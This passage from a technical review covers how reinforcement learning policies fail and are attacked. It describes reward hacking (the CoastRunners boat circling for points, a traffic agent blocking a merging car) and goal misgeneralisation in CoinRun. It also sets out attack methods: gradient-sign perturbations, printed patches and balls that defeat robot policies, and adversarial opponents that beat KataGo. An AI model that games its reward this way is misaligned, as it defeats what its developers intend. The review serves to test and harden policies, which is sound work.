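| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball in red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
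| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Bank Heist: two police cars in pursuit | 1,064 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, which held up best of the six, lost more than half of its performance in 10 games. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, DQN made 27 crossings through moving traffic but none when every car had stopped.

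Because a change can also make points easier or harder to get, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play in each version:

performance change = [ (changed score − random) − (original score − random) ] / (original score − random)

In Ms. Pac-Man, random play scores 244 points in the original maze and 202 in the new one. DQN's margin over random play fell 90% in the new maze, from 3,988 points to 400. The human margin also fell, but only by 37%, from 753 to 472.

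Some of the human improvement may come from practice, because everyone played the original version first. A group that played the original twice would have shown how much. The averages are uncertain, with only eight or nine people per game, and the 95% intervals for Pong overlap. But neither problem with the human data explains why agents that had trained for 200 million frames scored far lower when the game became easier.

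The paper's title also overstates the result. The participants were beginners who lost at Pong by about 15 points before the change and 12 after it. DQN went from winning by 19 to losing by 15, which made it about as bad as the beginners. The study measures how well players adapt rather than their skill. It also leaves out the strongest agents, such as MuZero and DreamerV3, so we can't assume they fail to the same degree.

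Testing several changes to one game can show which cues a policy depends on. An agent trained with PPO, the method GIGAFLOW also uses, scored 391 in Breakout. It scored 413 with all the bricks coloured red, and 4 with the paddle and ball coloured red. It evidently relied on the colour of the paddle or the ball, but not on the colours of the bricks.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive simplified pictures showing only where the objects are. This nearly eliminated the sensitivity to colour. When the colours of River Raid changed, ordinary PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 368, while the version with simplified pictures went from 7,958 to 7,850. Its lower starting score may partly reflect shorter training, 40 million frames instead of 200 million. Against the motionless Pong opponent, it won by 12 points, while ordinary PPO lost by 15. But it scored zero in Freeway once the cars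 had stopped.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts on the left and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. A program generates the levels, so a policy can't succeed by memorising a few of them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, reports that with enough levels and training time a policy becomes nearly optimal on all CoinRun levels, but the coin was at the far right in all of them.

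Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, with 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

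An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it anyway, so the team calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin as a baseline. Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the far right missed it less often than this, so they may not have ignored it completely.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in terms of behaviour. It occurs when a policy earns little reward in new conditions and its path fits the pursuit of some other reward better than it fits a policy without any goal. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability that a path was goal-directed. It was above 99.9% for a path to the target's former location and about 7% for the path of a policy that got stuck. The calculation is impractical for larger systems because it must cover every goal the policy might have.

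A robot that gets stuck can still cause an accident, but one that moves skilfully towards the wrong place can get much further before anyone stops it.

Developers cannot reliably read an agent's goal from its value function, or critic. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, so the critic, like the policy, had learned the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, yet the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Even an accurate critic would therefore not guarantee that the policy pursues the right goal.

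### How much variety is enough

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun training levels (2,000 in a training set of 100,000), the agents missed it far less often, and placing it randomly in more levels helped further. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere.

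Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese spread over larger and larger areas around that corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large, even though the corner was already an unreliable guide to where the cheese was.

Varying one feature during training also does not teach an agent which of the other features matter. In a second maze, the training target was a yellow diagonal line in random positions, so location was no longer a clue. When the agent was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on whether the developers cared about the colour or the shape, and the training did not distinguish between the two.

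Another remedy is to let the agent adapt after training. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) learned on the usual levels and then kept learning on levels with moved coins, without any reward information there. The paper presents this as a case of correct goal generalisation. But the method needs access to the new conditions, so it is less useful against unforeseen changes.

### Rewards that leave something out

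The best-known example of reward misspecification comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained an agent on it in 2016. The agent found a place where targets kept reappearing and circled there to keep hitting them. On average, it scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

A policy with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on its reward when conditions change, but the boat scored very well, so its reward could not have revealed the problem. The tester has to measure the result people wanted, which here was the boat's finishing position.

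Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied whether the effects of a misspecified reward get worse as agents become more capable. They used four simulations: controlling road traffic, setting rules during an epidemic, giving insulin treatment and playing the Atari game River Raid. They wrote nine slightly wrong rewards, called *proxies*, and used the true aim only for evaluation. Some proxies gave the wrong weight to one part of the aim, some replaced it with a related quantity, and one measured only part of the road. The main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks.

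In five of the nine cases, the agents did badly on the true aim, and larger networks tended to do better on the proxy and worse on the aim. In four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. One case involved cars merging onto a highway. The true aim included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the controlled car merge, which slowed the others a little, while large ones stopped it on the slip road, where it didn't slow them.

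Invented numbers show why this pays. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 drive at 25 metres a second. If it stays put, the others drive at 30, and the average is

(20 × 30 + 1 × 0) / 21 ≈ 28.6 metres a second.

The average speed rises, but one car never reaches its destination. Both rewards favour smooth traffic, and a developer who had tested only small networks would not have seen the problem.

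Training time and precision of control mattered as well as network size. In River Raid, one proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, and the true score rose along with the proxy, then fell as training continued. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true one. A system that has passed its tests may therefore need new ones after longer training or a hardware upgrade, even if its reward stays the same.

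In four of the nine cases, larger networks caused no such problem, so an imperfect reward doesn't always become dangerous. When the team rewarded agents in River Raid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and also collected more ordinary points. The simulations were small by current standards, and the abrupt changes may come at different points, or not at all, in other systems.

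Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy that people had checked. They measured how often each detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where 50% is no better than guessing. One detector reached 88.9% on a traffic task but only 45.2% on the epidemic task. Each detector in the comparison fell below 60% on at least one task, so none would be a reliable safeguard on its own.

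Changing the reward can work when the developers know what it is missing. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching enemies also earns points, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritize punching. That may partly explain why the agents' scores collapsed when the enemies disappeared. Delfosse and colleagues added rewards based on the relations between objects, and their agents reached 100% on a measure of completing the level.

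### What strong agents' models of a game get wrong

Some agents learn a model of the game, but developers who look for failures only inside that model may miss some, because the model can be wrong. As described in the section on Atari, policies trained entirely inside such models of Pong did badly in the real game. The models' errors were hard to see when each agent's own policy chose the actions, because the policy and model had developed together and produced sequences that looked consistent. Lu and colleagues exposed the errors by letting a separately trained policy play inside the models. In one model the player's paddle disappeared, and in another it didn't respond properly to commands.

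They suspected that the ball had too little influence on training. If a ball covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in an image, a model that erases it still gets 99.9% of the image right. They therefore added a penalty for errors in the ball's pixels, averaged over those pixels so that the ball's small size no longer mattered:

total error = image error + λ × average squared error in the ball's pixels + other terms

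The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Lu and colleagues trained new versions of five models on the same recorded games, with and without the penalty. For four of the models, the penalty raised the real-game scores of policies trained inside them by 5.8 to 12.0 points. The best of these policies still lost by one point on average. The score for the fifth model, STORM, stayed at −21, probably because STORM's main fault was its poor response to commands.

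Like deleting a misleading cue, this remedy requires a person to know in advance what matters, in this case the ball. It is also harder to apply to something that has no location on the screen, such as a rule of the game.

### Do people fail in the same way?

Defenders of learned controllers could reply that people rely on cues too, and that wider training removes most of these failures. The first point is true. People in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment did worse in the new maze, possibly because they had memorised safe routes, although Blüml and colleagues also suggest tiredness. But most agents collapsed in the other simplified games, and people did not.

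The second half is well supported, and the 2025 results do not refute it. Blüml and colleagues tested agents each trained on a single version of a game, so they could not show how agents with more varied training would have done. The CoinRun experiments suggest that even a little variety in training might have prevented some of the failures. In driving, the policies in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* collided far less often after training on more maps, but that experiment measured general driving skill and did not test for misplaced goals.

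An agent can collect more data without encountering a wider range of situations. The agents that Lu and colleagues examined in 2026 kept collecting new experience, but an agent's experience comes mostly from situations that its own policy leads to. A hundred thousand CoinRun levels with the coin on the right contain no information about what to do when the coin is on the left. Testing on more levels of the same kind doesn't help either, because an agent could complete millions of them without a failure and still run past a coin that someone had moved.

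Wider training therefore works best against changes developers have thought of. To find others, testers can list the things that always appeared together in training, such as a coin and a wall or a ball and a paddle, and separate them one pair at a time. They should keep some of these versions out of training. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may otherwise overfit to the published variations, and a good score on those would then be weak evidence of how the agent would handle other changes.

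## Testing and hardening a policy against altered sensor inputs

The tests described so far changed the game, the level or the reward. An attacker can also alter a policy's sensor inputs without changing the environment. For example, an altered camera image can make a robot grasp at empty air even though the cup it is reaching for has not moved. Accidental sensor errors can have the same effect, but an attacker can search for the error that does the most damage.

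### Stating the threat

Calling a policy "robust" means little until the tester says who could change what, by how much, and with what knowledge of the policy.

An attacker with access to the software can change every number in an image, while one with access only to the room has to place or alter an object there, so that its pattern reaches the policy through the camera. Digital tests usually limit the attack by ε, the most that any single number in the input may change, whereas physical tests limit it by the size of the object.

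Demontis and colleagues call an attack *white-box* if the attacker knows everything about the system, *black-box* if the attacker knows nothing, and *grey-box* in between. An attacker without access to the policy can train a substitute for the same task, compute a perturbation against the substitute and try it on the target. A perturbation *transfers* if it also works on the target. Few outsiders have white-box knowledge, but the developer does, so a white-box test is the natural way to look for the worst case.

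Researchers also call a policy "robust" when it withstands altered dynamics, such as a heavier load or a slippery floor. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing this with robustness to altered observations. A policy hardened against one kind of change may still fail under the other.

### The gradient-sign attack on Atari agents

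Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) were the first to demonstrate such attacks on trained reinforcement learning policies, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. A month earlier, in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) had altered the images a Pong agent received while it was still learning.

Huang and colleagues used the *fast gradient sign method*, which researchers had developed for image classifiers. It calculates the perturbation η as

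η = ε × sign( ∇ₓ J(θ, x, y) )

Here x is the image, θ is the network's parameters and y is the probabilities the policy gives to each action. J is small when the policy gives one action a much higher probability than the others. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase J. The method uses only that direction and changes every number by ε, which makes the policy less likely to choose the action it would otherwise have taken. It assumes that this action was a good one.

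Tiny changes to an agent's input can alter its choice of action because their effects add up. The agents received four images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Suppose each number influences the choice of action equally strongly, with weight w, and an attacker changes each one by ε. If every change pushes in the harmful direction, the total effect is 28,224 × ε × w. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect is only √28,224 × ε × w, or 168 × ε × w. The attacker's changes therefore have 168 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size.

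The team used three algorithms to train policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, then attacked them. In many cases, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. The DQN policies tended to be the most vulnerable. Attacks did the most damage when they could concentrate the same total change in a few pixels. In one Pong example, the best perturbation of this kind added a false ball below the real one.

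Black-box attacks also worked. Perturbations computed on a policy trained from a different random starting point did less harm than white-box ones, and those computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm did the least. Even these lowered the score significantly in most games.

An ε of 0.001 is smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, which is 1/255, or about 0.004. Saving the altered image in such a file would restore the original. An attacker would therefore have to change the pixel values inside the software and could not carry out this attack through a camera.

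### One bad action changes what comes next

When a policy takes a wrong action, it changes the state it has to continue from, possibly to one it rarely met in training, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph can still label the next correctly. However, the policy may also have time to recover from its mistake.

The timing of an attack therefore matters. In Pong, a wrong movement just before the ball arrives loses a point, while the same movement usually does no harm when the ball is flying towards the opponent. An attacker who waits for the right moments can do a lot of damage by altering only a few images, so the share of altered images is a poor measure of the danger. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Lin and colleagues, who attacked only some of the time steps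 and planned a series of perturbations that lured the agent into a state of their choice.

Control is also harder to attack in one respect, because the state may change before the attacker has finished computing a perturbation for it. Some attackers therefore prepare a *universal* perturbation in advance, a single pattern that works in many states.

### The worst-case return

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Zhang and colleagues formalized the problem with a *state-adversarial* version, which adds for each state s a set B(s) of all the observations that the attacker may show the policy. The policy acts on the false observation ŝ, while the world continues from the true state s.

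The *worst-case return* of a policy is its expected return against the most damaging attacker that B allows. It satisfies

V*(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′) ]

where π(a | ŝ) is the probability that the policy takes action a when it sees ŝ, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world then moves to s′. The attacker takes later states into account, so it may accept a small loss now to cause a larger one later.

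Two policies with the same average return can have very different worst cases. Suppose a robot comes to two doors, one of them open, and a sensor shows which. The first policy follows the sensor. It earns 10 for getting through and −50 for hitting a closed door. The sensor is wrong by accident in one run out of 30, so the average return is

(29 × 10 − 50) / 30 = 8

The second policy ignores the doors and takes a longer route, which always earns 8. The two policies would score equally in a test under ordinary conditions. If an attacker can choose the sensor reading, the first policy earns −50 every time, while the second still earns 8.

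Hardening a policy can also conflict with its ordinary performance. Zhang and colleagues built a task with three states in which the right action gives a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the best ordinary policy has a return of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. An attacker who can make any state look like any other can make this policy choose the wrong action every time, which reduces its return to 0. A policy that picks between the two actions at random has an expected return of 50 with or without the attacker, because it doesn't use the observation.

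An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any other. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is not guaranteed when an attacker alters the policy's inputs. Sometimes no policy is best in every state, because protecting one state means giving up return in another.

### Penalising sudden changes of action

If a small change in the observation can't change the action much, an attacker gains little. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a bound. For any policy,

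largest loss of return ≤ α × largest change in action probabilities

α = 2 × [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] × largest reward

The change in probabilities is the *total variation distance*. It is 0 if the policy acts identically on the true and false observations, and 1 if it never takes the same action on both.

The bound is very loose. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 2 × 9,901 = 19,802. No policy can lose more than 100 under these settings, so the bound is informative only if the probabilities change by less than 100 / 19,802, or about half a percentage point. The bound is a good reason to train for smoothness, but it is rarely useful as a guarantee for a finished policy.

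The training method adds a penalty to the usual objective. For each state the policy visits, the program looks for the allowed observation that changes the action most and penalises that change. For DQN, the penalty reaches its minimum only if the preferred action scores higher than all others by a set margin on every allowed observation. The program can search for a bad observation, which takes little computation but may miss the worst one, or use *convex relaxation*, which calculates an upper limit on the effect of any allowed observation.

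The table gives average scores without an attack and under the strongest attack the team tried. In the games, the attacker could change each pixel by 1/255. The last three rows are for simulated walking robots trained with PPO. The penalty uses convex relaxation in the games and the search method for the robots.

| Task | Ordinary policy | Trained on attacked observations | Trained with the smoothness penalty |
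|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 10 → −21 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway | 34 → 0 | 25 → 0 | 30 → 30 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | 1,235 → 1,232 |
| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4,912 → 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 |

Changing each pixel by one brightness step made a policy that had played Pong perfectly lose every point. The same attack had no effect on a policy trained with the penalty. In Freeway, however, the hardened policy made 12% fewer crossings than the original when neither was attacked. A policy trained with the search version of the penalty made almost as many crossings as the original without an attack, at 33.9, but fell to 23.7 under attack.

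In the robot tasks, the penalty slightly improved performance without attacks in Hopper and Walker2d and raised it by a quarter in Humanoid. But the hardened Hopper policy still lost 60% of its return under attack. Because training results vary from run to run, the team trained each kind of PPO policy at least 15 times. Most of the hardened policies withstood attacks better than the ordinary ones.

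### Training against an adversary

Zhang and colleagues found that attacking a policy during training, so that it could learn from the experience, made things worse (third column of the table). The simulated robots learned little. The game policies learned more, but under attack they did no better than policies trained without attacks. One difficulty is that the agent collects its experience while under attack, so an agent that fails early sees few examples of success.

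A more careful version trains both the attacker and the policy. While the policy is fixed, training the attacker is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker receives the true state, its action is the false observation it shows the policy, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* alternates between training such an attacker and training the policy against it. The attacker learns to plan ahead, which a gradient-sign attack on a single image can't do. It only alters observations, whereas the trained opponents in the next section act in the world themselves.

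A perfect attacker would reveal the policy's exact worst-case return, but a neural network only approximates one, so a policy that withstands it may still fail against a better attacker. Demontis and colleagues describe adversarial training in general as a heuristic without formal guarantees. Training against a neural network attacker also takes more computing time, because there are two networks to train, and it may make the policy cautious even when nobody is attacking.

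### Estimating the worst case directly

A developer can instead train a second critic to estimate the worst-case return from the equation above, then train the policy to raise both this estimate and the ordinary one. In the example with the doors, such a policy would learn to take the longer way. The developer weights the two estimates according to how much ordinary return they will give up for protection.

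If the states fit in a table and the policy is fixed, repeatedly applying the equation gives the exact worst-case return, as Zhang and colleagues proved. With a neural network, this guarantee disappears, and a poor estimate can be badly misleading. The team's attacks on the ordinary Walker2d policy show how much depends on the estimate:

| Attack on Walker2d | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | 4,620 |
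| Random noise | 4,480 |
| Attack guided by the critic from training | 4,589 |
| Attack that changes the action as much as possible | 4,469 |
| Attack guided by a new critic trained for the purpose | 914 |

A tester who stopped after the first three attacks would have concluded that this policy was robust. The last attack learns its own estimate of the policy's Q-values, with extra training to keep that estimate stable under small changes. Any attack gives only an upper limit on the worst-case return, because a stronger attack may lower the return further. Testers who report that a policy is robust should therefore name the attacks they used and describe how much effort they put into them.

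### Certified bounds

A *certificate* is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can have a specified effect. Convex relaxation can provide a certificate for a single action. In Pong and Freeway, Zhang and colleagues could prove that no allowed perturbation would change the action for any image in their test episodes, so the score would stay the same too.

In Bank Heist, the proof covered 98.4% of the actions, which leaves about 16 in every 1,000 decisions where an attacker might change the action. After one such change, the game may continue in a way the test never recorded, and the remaining certificates no longer apply. In Road Runner, the proof covered only 47.5% of the actions, but the attacks the team tried did not lower the score, so the policy may well be robust even though the proof doesn't show it. For most tasks, the team considers a certified return impossible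 with this approach.

*Randomised smoothing* can certify a result for a whole episode. The developer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, both in testing and in use, and measures the probability p that the policy still reaches a target, such as finishing a task. The noise hides small deliberate changes. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the probability of success under attack is at least

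Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B / σ )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. B is the total size of the attack over the episode, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Suppose the policy succeeds in 99% of noisy runs, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33. If B equals σ, the guarantee is Φ(1.33), or 91%. It falls to 63% if B is 2σ and to 25% if B is 3σ.

If a policy completes about 300 runs with noisy sensor inputs without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its success rate under that noise is at least 99%. A certificate based on simulated runs holds only in the simulator used.

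The drawback of randomised smoothing is the amount of noise it needs. If an attacker changes all 28,224 numbers in one Atari input by 1/255, the size of the change is 168 / 255 ≈ 0.66. Over 1,000 decisions it grows to √1,000 × 0.66 ≈ 21. To cover such an attack, σ would have to be around 20 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the noise would completely hide the image. Randomised smoothing is therefore more useful against an attacker who can alter only a few observations, or for a robot with a dozen sensor values instead of thousands of pixels.

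A printed pattern changes the image too much for certificates of this kind to cover. A pattern that covers 5% of a single 84 × 84 image and turns black pixels white changes about 353 pixels by 1 each, so the Euclidean norm of the change is already about 19.

### Robot policies and printed patterns

Recent tests have focused on vision-language-action models, most of which learn by imitation. The results therefore concern learned controllers in general and don't show whether reinforcement learning makes a policy more or less vulnerable.

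In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) designed patches that disturb how a model matches images to words. The method needs no knowledge of the model's architecture or the robot arm. In LIBERO, a simulated set of household tasks, the patches made several models fail much more often, and the paper reports that its defence reduced the damage. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) reports failure rates above 60% from attacks on images and instructions together.

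Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, tested how well one pattern works on policies the attacker has never seen. They optimised a 25-centimetre-wide square patch against the FastWAM policy, then placed it beneath an object in the simulated scene and ran five policies 400 times each. As a control, they repeated the test with a patch of random colours.

| Policy | Success without a patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
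|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 96% | 62% | 33% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 37% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 39% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 26% |

The attackers used nothing from the last four policies, yet the patch lowered each one's success rate by 46 to 67 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on where the patches lay, and the policies succeeded in 50% to 91% of runs when the same patches were elsewhere on the table.

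FastWAM lost 33 points, more than half of its total loss, to the random patch, which nobody had optimised. The attack test therefore uncovered an ordinary safety problem, because a colourful place mat might have a similar effect. LaWAM lost only 7 points to the random patch, so almost all of its loss came from the optimisation.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their attack on a real robot. They first optimised the surface of a small ball in simulation, using only the models' outputs, which took about a week on one graphics processor. In the simulator, the ball lowered the average success of two models by 31 to 40 percentage points, and in cluttered scenes with changing light both succeeded only about 2% of the time. The team then 3D-printed the ball and placed it in front of a two-armed robot. Over five tasks, average success fell from 43% to 18% for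 the model RDT and from 60% to 28% for π0.

The experiment had no plain ball for comparison. Given Liu and colleagues' results, some of the drop in performance probably came from the presence of an unfamiliar object and not from its pattern. The paper also doesn't say how many times the real robot attempted each task. About 35 attempts with a patterned ball and 35 with a plain one would have given an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 60% and 28%.

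### What survives outside the computer

The faint, pixel-by-pixel perturbations of 2017 don't work on physical objects, because the camera adds noise, the viewing angle changes, and rounding alone can remove them. Large, visible patterns work better, particularly if the attacker optimises them over many angles, distances and lighting conditions. The real ball kept about four-fifths of the effect it had in simulation on the same five tasks. Its effect was weaker with fewer cameras. In simulation, the loss was 31 to 40 points with three cameras and 14 to 19 with one.

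Attacks on driving policies are further from a real-world demonstration. A survey by Demontis and colleagues found six attacks on reinforcement learning for driving tasks, and nobody had tried any of them on a real vehicle. Four were meant to make the car leave its lane or drive badly, and only two of those four used methods an attacker could plausibly carry out on a real road. The survey found just one defence designed for driving.

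A car is also harder to fool than a robot arm with fixed cameras. As the car moves, the size and angle of a pattern in its camera images keep changing, and the car may combine cameras with radar and laser sensors. According to the survey, Jia and colleagues showed that fooling the component that detects objects is not enough to change the output of a vehicle's whole detection system. A policy like GIGAFLOW's receives a list of positions, so it could be misled only through errors in the system that produces the list. But it has no image to check the list against.

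### Are such attacks practical?

Most published attacks assume knowledge or access that a real attacker wouldn't have. Only about a third of the attacks that Demontis and colleagues surveyed were black-box. For the driving attacks, it was unclear whether anyone could compute the perturbations fast enough to affect a moving car. Someone with physical access to a robot can usually sabotage it more easily by cutting its power than by altering its sensor inputs.

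This objection is largely right for faint digital perturbations. An attacker who can rewrite the camera image inside a controller can probably also send false commands to the motors, so ordinary computer security is the better defence. The objection is also reasonable for road vehicles, as far as the surveyed evidence goes.

It is much weaker for robot arms. A universal pattern needs no computation during the attack, the 2026 patches worked on policies that the attackers had no access to, and the printed ball needed no access to the robot's software. Many robots may also share a publicly available base model, so an attacker could practise on something very close to the target. A patterned object is less noticeable than a pulled plug, and the failures it causes look like ordinary mistakes.

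These tests are useful even where no attacker is likely, because a sensor fault, a reflection or a new tablecloth could by chance resemble a harmful perturbation. Searching for the worst case shows how bad the result could be, but not how often it would happen. For a robot arm, it is sensible to test unfamiliar but harmless objects first, since this needs no expertise, and then objects optimised to make the policy fail. A policy that fails the first test needs more varied training before anyone spends a week optimising a pattern against it.

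## Testing a policy against opponents trained to beat it

Another driver or a rival player can usually affect a policy only through actions it observes in their shared environment, not by altering its camera image. An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to make one particular policy fail through such actions. It makes only moves that the rules or physics allow, so protecting the sensors and software doesn't stop it.

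### How the test works

The tester freezes the policy under test, which researchers call the *victim*, and trains a second policy that earns its reward when the victim fails. Because the victim no longer changes, it becomes part of the adversary's environment. If the victim takes action b in state s with probability π(b | s), the adversary's action a leads to state s′ with probability

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

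where P describes the original two-player game. As with the trained attackers on sensor inputs, what remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one learner. The tester doesn't need to see inside the victim, only to play against it many times. Freezing it is also realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then stop changing it.

In games where one side's gain is the other side's loss, a policy's weakness can be measured by its *exploitability*, which is how much more the best possible opponent scores against it than against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw, perfect play holds any opponent to an average of 0.5. A policy that always plays rock loses every round to paper, so its exploitability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A policy that chooses at random has an exploitability of 0. Both policies average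 0.5 against opponents who choose at random, so average performance against those opponents doesn't show which policy is weaker.

Here too, a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a stronger one may exist. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports tests of 432 training settings for one attack that alters sensor inputs, run on six hardened policies. The settings that did the most damage mostly differed from policy to policy, so a tester has to tune the adversary separately for each one.

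### Humanoid robots that won without standing up

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the method on simulated robots. The victims were existing policies that had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversaries received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

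In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. The runner's normal opponent stopped it in 47% of games, while an adversary trained to beat it stopped it in 86%. Instead of standing up, the adversary dropped to the ground and lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the team replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed value, so the runner could no longer see what the opponent was doing.

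| Opponent | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but became almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner observed, with almost no physical obstruction. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of these games, so strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner. The adversary had found particular postures that disrupted the runner's policy.

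The attack did not work everywhere. In sumo wrestling, where the robot that falls first loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but two others lost only 62% and 45% of games, less often than against normal opponents. Adversaries did much worse with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary is more effective when it controls more of what the victim observes, which here is 24 joint positions for a humanoid and 15 for a four-legged robot. But four-legged robots are probably also harder to knock over, which could explain the difference too.

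The team then retrained the runner against a mixture of the adversary and the normal blocker. The adversary's win rate fell to around 10%, but the runner lost somewhat more often to the normal blocker. When the team repeated the attack on the retrained runner, the new adversary won at least as often as the first had. It won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, which, unlike the first adversary's method, required physical contact.

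### Beating a superhuman Go program

Those robots moved worse than people do, so their weaknesses might simply have come from a lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses a neural network to search ahead, and researchers measure the search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than any human player.

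The adversary also searched ahead, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose, because an untrained adversary would have lost every game against the strong versions and learned little.

Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing time used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early under a scoring rule that favoured the adversary. After the researchers added a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

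They repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a much deeper weakness. The second adversary leads KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| Visits per move by KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
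| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the last figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even at the low end, more search clearly doesn't solve the problem, since ten million visits already take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training this adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, which is a substantial amount. But the adversary loses to amateurs, so the team had not simply trained a better Go program.

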